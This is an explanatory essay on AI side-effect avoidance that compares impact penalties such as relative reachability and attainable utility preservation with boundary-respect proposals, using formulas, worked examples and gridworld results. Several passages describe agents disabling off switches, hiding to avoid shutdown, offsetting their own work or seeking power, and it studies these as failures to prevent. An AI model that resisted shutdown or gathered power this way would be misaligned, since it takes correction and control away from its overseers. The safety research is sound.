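# Boundary respect compared with impact measures and side-effect avoidance in AI

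## What problem are both approaches meant to solve?

The designers of an artificial agent usually specify a goal and leave the agent to find the means. An agent that pursues the goal efficiently can do damage that nobody told it to avoid, and a more capable agent can do more of it. Two families of proposals aim to limit this damage without first perfecting the goal. In one, designers penalize the agent for changing the world, or what remains achievable in it, more than the task needs. The formula that scores the change is called an impact measure. In the other, designers forbid the agent to intrude on the domain of a person or another agent. The edge of that domain is called a boundary or membrane.

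*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of the problem. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. This can happen even when the robot works as designed, because its objective covers only one feature of the room and gives the others no weight. The robot would therefore break any number of vases to save one second. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that an agent causes but that its task does not require and its objective does not mention. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds the example of a program that needlessly deletes files while removing a computer virus.

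### Lists of forbidden effects, and human values

The quickest fix is to give the robot a negative reward for breaking the vase, which works for that vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can identify and penalise every such disruption in advance.

The difficulty grows as the AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider the goal "cure this person's cancer". A weak AI with this goal looks for compounds that attack cancer cells. A powerful one could also satisfy it by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. So the designers add a prohibition on killing, then one on imprisoning people, then one on reducing their happiness or sense of liberty. Each gain in power lets the AI cause new effects, and the list of prohibitions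 has to cover them before anyone has seen them happen.

Writing a separate list for each task also duplicates work. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different tasks, but neither should knock over the furniture. Because of this overlap, Amodei and colleagues suggest looking for one general criterion that could transfer between tasks.

At the other extreme, designers could give the AI a full account of what people value, and the AI could work out from it how much the vase matters. An AI that had this account and was motivated to act on it would need no separate rule about side effects. But the account would have to rank every outcome the AI might bring about, including outcomes people disagree about, and a powerful optimiser could exploit an error anywhere in the ranking.

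Neither family attempts this. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the impact literature, describes that literature's concern as the "do nothing else" part of an instruction, meaning that the agent does its task and leaves the rest alone. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple has proposed defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings as a target for advanced AI. In a January 2023 comment, reproduced in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he called that target "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'".

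Such crude rules have a chance of working because an agent's surroundings are often the result of choices people made, such as where to put the vase. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because such effects disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, argues that an agent can steer clear of harmful side effects only if it knows how much each thing around it matters compared with its goal, including things to which the reward function gives no weight. This seems right insofar as telling harmful side effects from harmless ones requires knowledge of values. Impact measures avoid this requirement by penalizing many harmless changes too, and boundary proposals avoid it by considering only changes that intrude on someone. With either approach, designers have to specify less but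 accept that some side effects will be misjudged.

### The penalised objective

Most of the impact literature uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Krakovna and colleagues model the environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, here a full description of the room that covers where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. When the agent takes an action, it receives a numerical reward and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

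The no-op is the action of doing nothing, and by assumption it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Designers can use it to define what would have happened without the agent, or without its latest action.

An impact penalty then enters as a second term in the reward. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The state that actually follows is sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state designers compare it with, such as the state of the room if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of deviation. Impact measures differ in their choice of baseline and d.

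Krakovna and colleagues use two small cases to explain what the formula has to achieve. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would by default do something irreversible, but only the first can avoid it, by taking slightly longer. A good criterion should therefore prevent breaking the vase but allow breaking the eggs.

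An example with invented numbers shows how a penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette. Suppose reaching B earns 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct path takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 6. Without a penalty, the agent takes the direct path because it scores 16 and the detour scores 14. If the broken vase counts once as one unit of deviation, the direct path scores 16 − β, so the agent takes the detour whenever β is greater than 2. Suppose also that making the omelette earns 10 points and breaks two eggs, each counting as one unit of deviation. Making it then scores 10 − 2β, which is better than doing nothing as long as β is less than 5. Any β between 2 and 5 gives the right answer in both cases.

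However, the formula does not test whether the task required an effect. It only compares the penalty for the effect with what the agent would lose by avoiding it. If the detour took 10 steps instead of 6, β would have to be above 6 to save the vase, but with β that high the other agent would refuse to make the omelette, so no single β would work for both.

Unlike a penalty, a constraint rules out an action no matter how much reward it would bring. Researchers have often used constraints in safe exploration, which aims to keep agents from doing irreparable harm while they learn. One such constraint is that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this constraint would forbid making an omelette, however much anyone wanted one, because no sequence of actions restores a broken egg. They conclude that constraints work well where designers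 know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general criterion for side effects.

Because a penalty is flexible, a large enough reward for the task can outweigh any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein write the same kind of objective as U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ takes the place of β. They recommend a task for which u has a maximum that the AI can get close to without much difficulty, while R is unbounded.

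Designers must still choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe because nobody knows beforehand how wide the useful range is, or whether there is one. After a million small reductions with no visible result, the next one might carry the AI past the useful range and into dangerous behaviour.

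### What a boundary is

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions, either in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. A cell membrane separates the inside of a cell from its surroundings, a person's skin separates the inside of the body from the outside, and a firewall separates a local network and its users from the rest of the internet. The separation is approximate because none of these barriers is a perfect seal. An agent respects a boundary if it influences what lies inside only through the ordinary inputs, such as a person's senses, unless the person or system has validly consented to more.

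A boundary is easier to turn into a constraint than "change" is, because it picks out something definite to leave alone. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, compares the AI he would like to an electrician, who has a goal (the repair) and a scope (the electrical work that the customer has agreed to). He considers it a mistake to combine goal and scope into one objective function. The penalised objective above would let the electrician read the customer's email if the repair were valuable enough, even though the customer agreed only to electrical work.

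### How the two ideas developed

The oldest precursor of the side-effects problem is the frame problem in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named and described in 1969. A reasoning program can be told that moving a box changes the box's position, but it cannot infer from this that the walls keep their colour, and listing everything that each action leaves unchanged is hopeless. Amodei et al. and Krakovna et al. both mention the resemblance without developing it. The parallel is only partial, because McCarthy and Hayes wanted a compact way to state what an action does not change, while the designer of the box-carrying robot wants one for stating what it should not change.

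*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought side effects to the attention of machine-learning researchers in 2016, but it proposed no finished method. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the distance between the present state and the initial one, but rejected this as naive because the agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other agents. They suggested instead comparing the agent's future with the future under a passive policy, but noted that stopping suddenly is not passive if a robot is carrying a heavy box. They also wanted agents to stay out of positions from which they could easily do harm. For instance, a cleaning robot should leave its water bucket outside a server room even when it has no plan to spill or use the water there.

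"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the costs that one party's actions impose on others. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. This idea is closer to respecting boundaries than to any impact measure.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider a more powerful AI. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on, and to give that world a non-zero probability they imagine sending the start signal through a noisy wire that occasionally fails. One of their proposals describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and penalises the AI if turning it on changes the probabilities of their values.

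Low impact and low side effects are separate aims, even though both use a distance from a baseline. Consider a slight slowing of Jupiter's moon Io. Someone who wants few harmful side effects would give Io's speed almost no weight, and would gladly accept the change in return for a cure for cancer. Someone who wants low impact would weight it above most things on Earth, because only an immensely powerful AI could slow Io. The baselines differ as well. An AI can match a low-impact baseline by doing nothing, but a designer worried about side effects may choose a baseline the AI can't reach, such as a world with no cancer and no terrible consequences. The AI then has to trade one departure from that world against another, perhaps in ways that nobody would approve of, such as controlling people to keep everything else on course.

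Most later work studied side effects in gridworlds, which are small grid-shaped simulations. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become for the AI to reach possible states. Alexander Turner and colleagues followed with attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals.

The boundary literature began separately. Critch published four posts between July and December 2022. In the first, he called boundaries a concept missing from utility theory, the mathematical theory of rational preference. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, published in October, formally defined boundaries and listed eight problems in AI alignment that a better notion of boundary should help with. One of the eight was impact regularisation, which uses an impact measure to penalise side effects.

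In December, Critch connected impact penalties to boundaries. An impact penalty is meant to let an AI recognise when its work is "too much", which for Critch will often mean violating the boundary of a living or life-supporting system. His examples are intruding on a person's privacy or freedom, moving money out of a company without the permission of the relevant stakeholders, and destroying a beautiful park to build a road. The park example suggests that he uses "boundary" broadly. He had already made the general claim in his August 2022 plan for Encultured AI, a company he co-founded. The plan, quoted in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, says that attempts to limit the harm from AI by minimising side effects can often be restated, more specifically, as respect for boundaries.

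The following example challenges that claim. Suppose the box-carrying robot can save time either by breaking a vase that nobody owns or by locking a person in a room. Breaking the vase is irreversible, but the vase is in no one's domain. Locking the door only moves a bolt a few centimetres, and the robot can undo it at any moment, but it takes away the person's freedom to leave. Which of these actions does each approach forbid, and which harms does each allow? Is respect for boundaries a special case of low impact, the principle underlying it, or a separate requirement that an AI would also have to meet?

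## How do relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure impact?

Designers must choose two parts of the penalised objective, the baseline s′ and the deviation measure d. Krakovna and colleagues treat these choices separately because each can cause its own kind of bad behaviour. A poor baseline may lead an agent to interfere in other people's affairs or undo its own good work, while a poor deviation measure may penalise it no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

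### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, which Amodei and colleagues rejected as naive. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a gridworld that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state. An agent that is penalized for departures from that state therefore has a reason to take the dish away, a behaviour called interference.

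The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. Krakovna and colleagues represent this world with an agent that takes the no-op at every step.

An example with a different belt shows the fault in the inaction baseline. A vase on this belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after the rescue the world differs from the baseline at every later step, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

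*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing from the same previous state, so doing nothing always has zero penalty. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the moment it earns the reward. After that, the vase stays safe whether the agent acts or not, so there is nothing left to offset.

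Turner and colleagues see each baseline as resting on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline makes sense if the world was already in good order when the agent arrived, the inaction baseline if processes already under way will put it in order, and the stepwise baseline if people and other processes keep adjusting the world in response to what the agent does.

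The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact right afterwards, as it would have been after a no-op, so comparing the two states shows no damage. A few steps later the vase falls, but it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

Designers can fix this with inaction rollouts. They simulate a run of no-ops from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compare the two futures. The vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state, where it has been put on the belt, and survives in the rollout from the baseline. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at one later time step, which is easy to compute but leaves out anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give distant steps less weight.

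Even with rollouts, the measured impact depends on what the no-op does. If an AI is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats changes very little, so the AI would receive almost no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer a baseline such as "keep following the road", but they know of no easy way to define one that works for every task.

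### Measuring the deviation

Both relative reachability and the simpler measure that preceded it start from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π, and the maximum picks the policy that does best. The discount factor γᵣ is at most 1. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state that the agent can reach for certain in ten steps has reachability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. If γᵣ is exactly 1, the number of steps no longer matters, and R is just the highest probability of ever getting there.

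The obvious measure of deviation is then unreachability, which says how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Any irreversible action raises the unreachability penalty to its maximum of 1. A robot that breaks one of a hundred vases can never return to the baseline, so it receives the full penalty and can break the other ninety-nine without increasing it. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault magnitude insensitivity. It matters most in tasks that need an irreversible step, because after that step the penalty can't rise any further and gives the agent no reason to be careful.

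Relative reachability instead looks at all the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state x in the set S of possible states, the formula takes the loss in reachability compared with the baseline and ignores any gain. It then averages these losses over S.

An invented example shows the difference. A room holds three vases that a robot can break but not mend, and nothing else in the room matters. Each vase is whole or broken, so the room has eight possible states. The robot can reach all eight while the vases are whole, four after breaking one, two after breaking two, and only one after breaking all three. If the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter (γᵣ = 1) and all the vases are whole in the baseline, the penalties are as follows.

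| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |

Relative reachability does grow with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room with many vases, the eleventh would add about 0.0005. So relative reachability solves the problem for small numbers of irreversible acts, but a robot that has already done a lot of such damage still has little reason to stop. This happens because the formula weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about reaching them, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback.

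Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designers choose a set ℛ of auxiliary reward functions, and Vᵣ(s) is the most reward that the agent could collect under reward function r if it started from s and pursued r alone. The measure is the average change in these values:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|ℛ|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

In the room with three vases, designers might use three auxiliary reward functions, each worth 1 while a particular vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. The penalty is then 1/3 for breaking one vase, 2/3 for two and 1 for all three, so breaking the third vase adds as much as breaking the first. The penalty rises evenly because the reward functions were chosen to match the vases, and other reward functions would give different penalties.

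Krakovna and colleagues fit both measures into one general form, which they call a value-difference measure:

d_VD(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over sources of value, wₓ is the weight of each source, and f converts a difference into a penalty. For relative reachability, the sources are states, Vₓ is the reachability of x, every weight is 1/|S|, and f(d) = max(d, 0), which counts only losses. For attainable utility, the sources are reward functions, every weight is 1/|ℛ|, and f(d) = |d|, which counts gains as well. Either measure can use either version of f. If designers choose one auxiliary reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state once and 0 otherwise, attainable utility gives the same values as reachability, so in this sense relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility.

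The stepwise baseline needs one change to the general form. In place of Vₓ(s), Krakovna and colleagues use a rollout value

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vₓ(s⁽ᵏ⁾)

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k no-ops from s, and γ is the ordinary discount factor for later rewards. This average over the rollout is what makes the agent pay for a vase that breaks several steps later.

### Why penalise gains?

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining abilities, as well as for losing them, to discourage it from resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it acts. The baseline then leaves it with almost no ability, since it can't pursue any goal after shutdown. If it hides in the factory or disables the off switch, it keeps its abilities, which is a large gain over the baseline. A measure that counts only losses would not discourage this. If gains count too,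 resisting shutdown becomes one of the most heavily penalised things the agent can do.

A penalty on increases also applies to useful gains. Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can hinder desirable changes more than a penalty on decreases alone.

### The first gridworld tests

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

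Besides the sushi belt and the vase belt, they used a room in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right. It could push the box back, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box, so it can't return to the exact starting state on either path. Since both actions are irreversible, a good penalty has to distinguish them by how much each one rules out.

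| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi belt | Vase belt | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass only if undiscounted | fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass only if undiscounted and counting losses alone | pass |
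| Inaction | Attainable utility | pass | mixed if counting losses alone, otherwise fail | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the moving belt puts the starting state out of reach whatever the agent does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and has no influence on the agent's choices. Undiscounted relative reachability passes the vase-belt test with the inaction baseline because the agent can put the vase back. This version doesn't penalize changes that the agent can reverse, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

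Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, but 0 on the box. So the two belts mainly test whether a penalty introduces new bad behaviour, and only the box tests whether it prevents a side effect that would otherwise happen.

The way β was chosen also made the tests easier than real use would be. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance function representing the designers' true preferences. Designers of a real system would not have such a function. The experiments therefore compare the penalties at well-chosen settings but do not show whether designers could find those settings in practice.

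A further test gave the agent an off switch that it could disable before the switch ended the episode. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, and to leave it alone when they counted gains too. Turner's argument about shutdown predicts this result. But the pattern did not hold in a different gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline here, because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment.

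### Attainable utility preservation in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues present AUP as protection for a designer who expects to make mistakes. The designer specifies a reward function, watches the agent, and corrects the function if something goes wrong. But if a robot has already broken expensive factory equipment, the correction does little good. The designer therefore wants the agent to stay able to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has specified it yet. Turner and colleagues propose preserving the agent's ability to pursue many other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one.

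Their penalty compares each action a with the no-op ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward that the agent could collect under auxiliary reward function i if it took action a now and pursued i as well as possible afterwards. The size of these values is arbitrary, since multiplying a reward function by ten changes nothing about the best way to pursue it. To remove this dependence on units, Turner and colleagues divide by a scaling term, the total that the agent could collect after doing nothing:

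scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ does the work of β. For this version of the scaling term, the auxiliary rewards have to be positive.

The tests used five gridworlds, each with its own side effect. The agent earned 1 for completing its task and lost 2, on a score it could not see, for causing the side effect. The five side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person (which removes the person from the grid), disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions by assigning every state a random value between 0 and 1, without any reference to crates or people.

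| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase belt | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting losses alone | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
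| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The version without rollouts fails the off-switch test because the Q-value of a no-op is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step onwards. If that goal rewards staying switched on, the agent would disable the switch one step later, so disabling it now seems to gain only one step, for a penalty of 1. The right comparison is with actually being shut down, which gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. Their rollouts fix this by comparing the agent's abilities after a run of no-ops that lasts until the ninth step.

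The table is weak evidence that AUP is better than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues tested a version of relative reachability that used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and both of its failures follow from those choices. They expect it to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. AUP clearly requires less computation. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, while AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary goal, and five random goals were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together.

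With the starting-state baseline, the two teams got different results for the off switch. In Krakovna's experiments, agents left the switch alone under every penalty, whereas in Turner's, the AUP agent disabled it unless λ was above 1. Penalty size may be one reason, since Krakovna's team tuned β up to 300 and Turner's standard λ was 0.67.

When the agent ends an episode by reaching the goal, it loses all ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so the penalty equals the scaling term and the agent receives 1 − λ. It therefore never finishes the task if λ is above 1. If λ is too small, the agent pushes the crate into the corner. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein considered this procedure unsafe for a powerful AI. A wide range of λ values worked in the gridworlds, but that doesn't show whether the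 same would be true for a more capable agent.

### SafeLife

These gridworlds have at most dozens of states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The board has billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread across it unpredictably. Wainwright and Eckersley judged that both relative reachability and AUP needed further research before they could work in large, changing environments.

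Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP there. Their agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells carried no reward, so any damage to them was a side effect. The side-effect score was the distance between the actual pattern of green cells at the end of an episode and the pattern that would have developed without the agent. An agent that disturbed nothing scored 0, and each disturbed pattern added about 4.

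Random rewards over such a large space would have taken far too long to learn. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on the agent's observations. The autoencoder compressed each view of the board to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward, though nobody chose what it represented. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise this number, then 3.9 million steps learning the actual task under a penalty for changing its ability to maximise the number.

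They compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. On the tuning task, AUP caused 27.8% of PPO's side effects and reached a higher reward part-way through training. On a version with more green cells, it caused 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward. When the task was to remove red cells, AUP earned a similar reward but avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. On boards where yellow cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% of PPO's side effects and earned 111% of its reward.

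They also trained an agent with a cruder penalty that counted how many cells differed from the starting state. On the task of removing red cells and on the board with more green cells, this agent avoided more side effects than AUP but earned less reward. On the boards with new yellow cells, it wandered and usually earned no reward. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about baselines, because the starting state is a reasonable reference only while nothing else is changing.

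Turner and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why AUP is less restrictive than counting cells. If the agent can get with certainty from state s to state s′ within k steps, and back within k steps, then its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. At the discount factor of 0.97 used in SafeLife, a change that takes one step to undo can shift attainable utility by at most 1, out of a maximum of about 33. The agent therefore incurs only a small penalty for moving crates if it can put them back.

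The SafeLife results are encouraging but less firm than they appear from the best percentage alone. In the main comparison, the agents were tested on the same boards they trained on, usually eight per set. In a separate series of runs on the tuning task with the same default settings, AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 27.8%. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training boards, although AUP still did better than PPO at every setting. When the final λ was much above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

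In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary goals led to fewer side effects, as one would expect if the method works by covering many possible goals, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most goals, so a single goal is enough to detect it. They also noticed that AUP often learned the task faster than PPO, and suggest that the penalty may have guided the learning. If so, part of AUP's success may have little to do with limiting impact.

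### Preserving future tasks

The methods so far define a side effect as lost ability but don't derive that definition from anything more basic. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from why the loss matters, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the robot breaks the vase while carrying the box, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. So the agent gets extra reward for how well it could carry out an unknown later task, defined as reaching a randomly drawn state.

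Used alone, this reward brings interference back, because an agent that wants to keep tasks involving food possible will take a person's meal away. To prevent this, the method caps the agent's credit at what it could have achieved if it had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. Suppose a goal is n steps away from the actual state and n′ steps away from the baseline state. In a deterministic world, the agent's reward for that goal is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The relative reachability penalty is γⁿ′ minus this reward. Since the agent cannot affect γⁿ′, maximising the reward is equivalent to minimising the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic worlds the method creates no incentive to interfere.

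The right comparison is harder to make in a random environment. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the visitor alone in that 10% of cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. It therefore has to know which case it is in, and nobody knows how to give it that information outside a simulator.

In gridworld tests, the version with a baseline avoided all side effects and all interference when the agent could compute the reward exactly. The largest test, with three boxes and three coins, needed a neural-network approximation because the exact method ran out of memory. With this approximation, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the additional reward.

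The 2020 paper also reversed the earlier recommendation about baselines: Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent never acted. For example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the future breakage when it opens the door. But once the door is open, doing nothing would let the vase break, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. If the agent had never acted, the vase would stay whole, so under the recommended baseline closing the door is worthwhile.

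They accept that this choice brings back offsetting. Closing the door is a good kind of offsetting, but putting the rescued vase back on the belt is bad because saving it was the task. They propose to leave this distinction to the task reward, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for lifting it off the belt. This seems reasonable, but the designer then has to define the task so that the agent never gains by undoing it. No single baseline handles both the open door and the vase belt without a task reward designed this way.

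### Limiting the AI's gain of power

Turner presents AUP as a way to prevent catastrophe as well as side effects such as broken vases. He defines power as a position from which an agent can more easily achieve many different goals, so an agent gains power if its attainable utility rises for nearly every auxiliary goal. Money, knowledge and copies of itself would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal is likely to be. Turner conjectures that this is the main reason a capable AI with the wrong goal would be catastrophic, since its best plans would take power away from people. If he is right, designers could prevent the catastrophe without correcting the goal, by penalising gains in power heavily enough.

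An AI whose task is to make paperclips can improve its production process slightly without becoming much better at anything else. Building many factories or copying itself would increase its ability to do almost everything, so the penalty would be large. Turning the planet into paperclips would use up the resources for every other goal, which is a large loss of ability.

On this view, the designers don't need a complete description of the world. Rearranging stars that the AI can never reach would move an enormous amount of matter but leave the AI's abilities unchanged, so it would incur no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, which uses millions of variables, would count this as a major impact.

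The formula also has to keep gains and losses from cancelling. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment, a single number for how much control an agent has over future states, could stay the same if the agent destroyed a vase but gained a different option. AUP takes the absolute change for each goal before adding the changes together, so a gain on one goal cannot offset a loss on another.

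Turner accepts that the restriction also hinders good purposes. An AI under a strict AUP penalty could not protect the world from other dangerous AIs by itself, because it would need power to do so. The argument for AUP also concerns people losing power, while the formula measures the AI's own abilities. AUP therefore relies on the AI's abilities changing when people lose power, which may not happen with every harm.

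*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, examines whether people can build smart agents that have limited impact and do not seek power, even without fully solving alignment. Its evidence for AUP comes from gridworlds and environments based on the Game of Life. Of the tests described above, the off-switch test comes closest to a contest over power between an agent and its designers, but the switch is a single square on a small grid.

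Turner has also come to doubt how he first presented the idea. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal a trained agent pursues, and describes reward as a signal that strengthens some behaviours during training. If that is correct, adding an impact penalty to the reward does not by itself produce an AI that tries to keep its impact low. What the AI learns would depend on which behaviours the penalty discouraged during training.

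### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers apply parts of these methods in new settings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses AUP in a design for agents that accept correction, and extends it to cases where the agent observes only part of the world's state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the same baselines and adopts the stepwise one, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave. Its penalty averages only negative changes, so it does not penalize gains. In the earlier experiments, this feature led agents to disable the off switch.

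Overman and Bayati made the most substantial change to AUP. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that the original method requires Q-functions for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to set λ, and guarantees nothing about how often the agent will misbehave. They keep the sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action but replace the Q-functions with any scores that a group of overseers can supply, such as ratings from smaller AI models. After each action they adjust λ according to

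λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the loss that the action caused, α is the average loss the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A harmful action makes the agent more cautious and a harmless one makes it slightly less so. The long-run average loss then stays at or below α, even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to defeat it. Overman and Bayati report that actual violation rates came close to the targets on a modified set of software-engineering tasks and on a set of text-based games.

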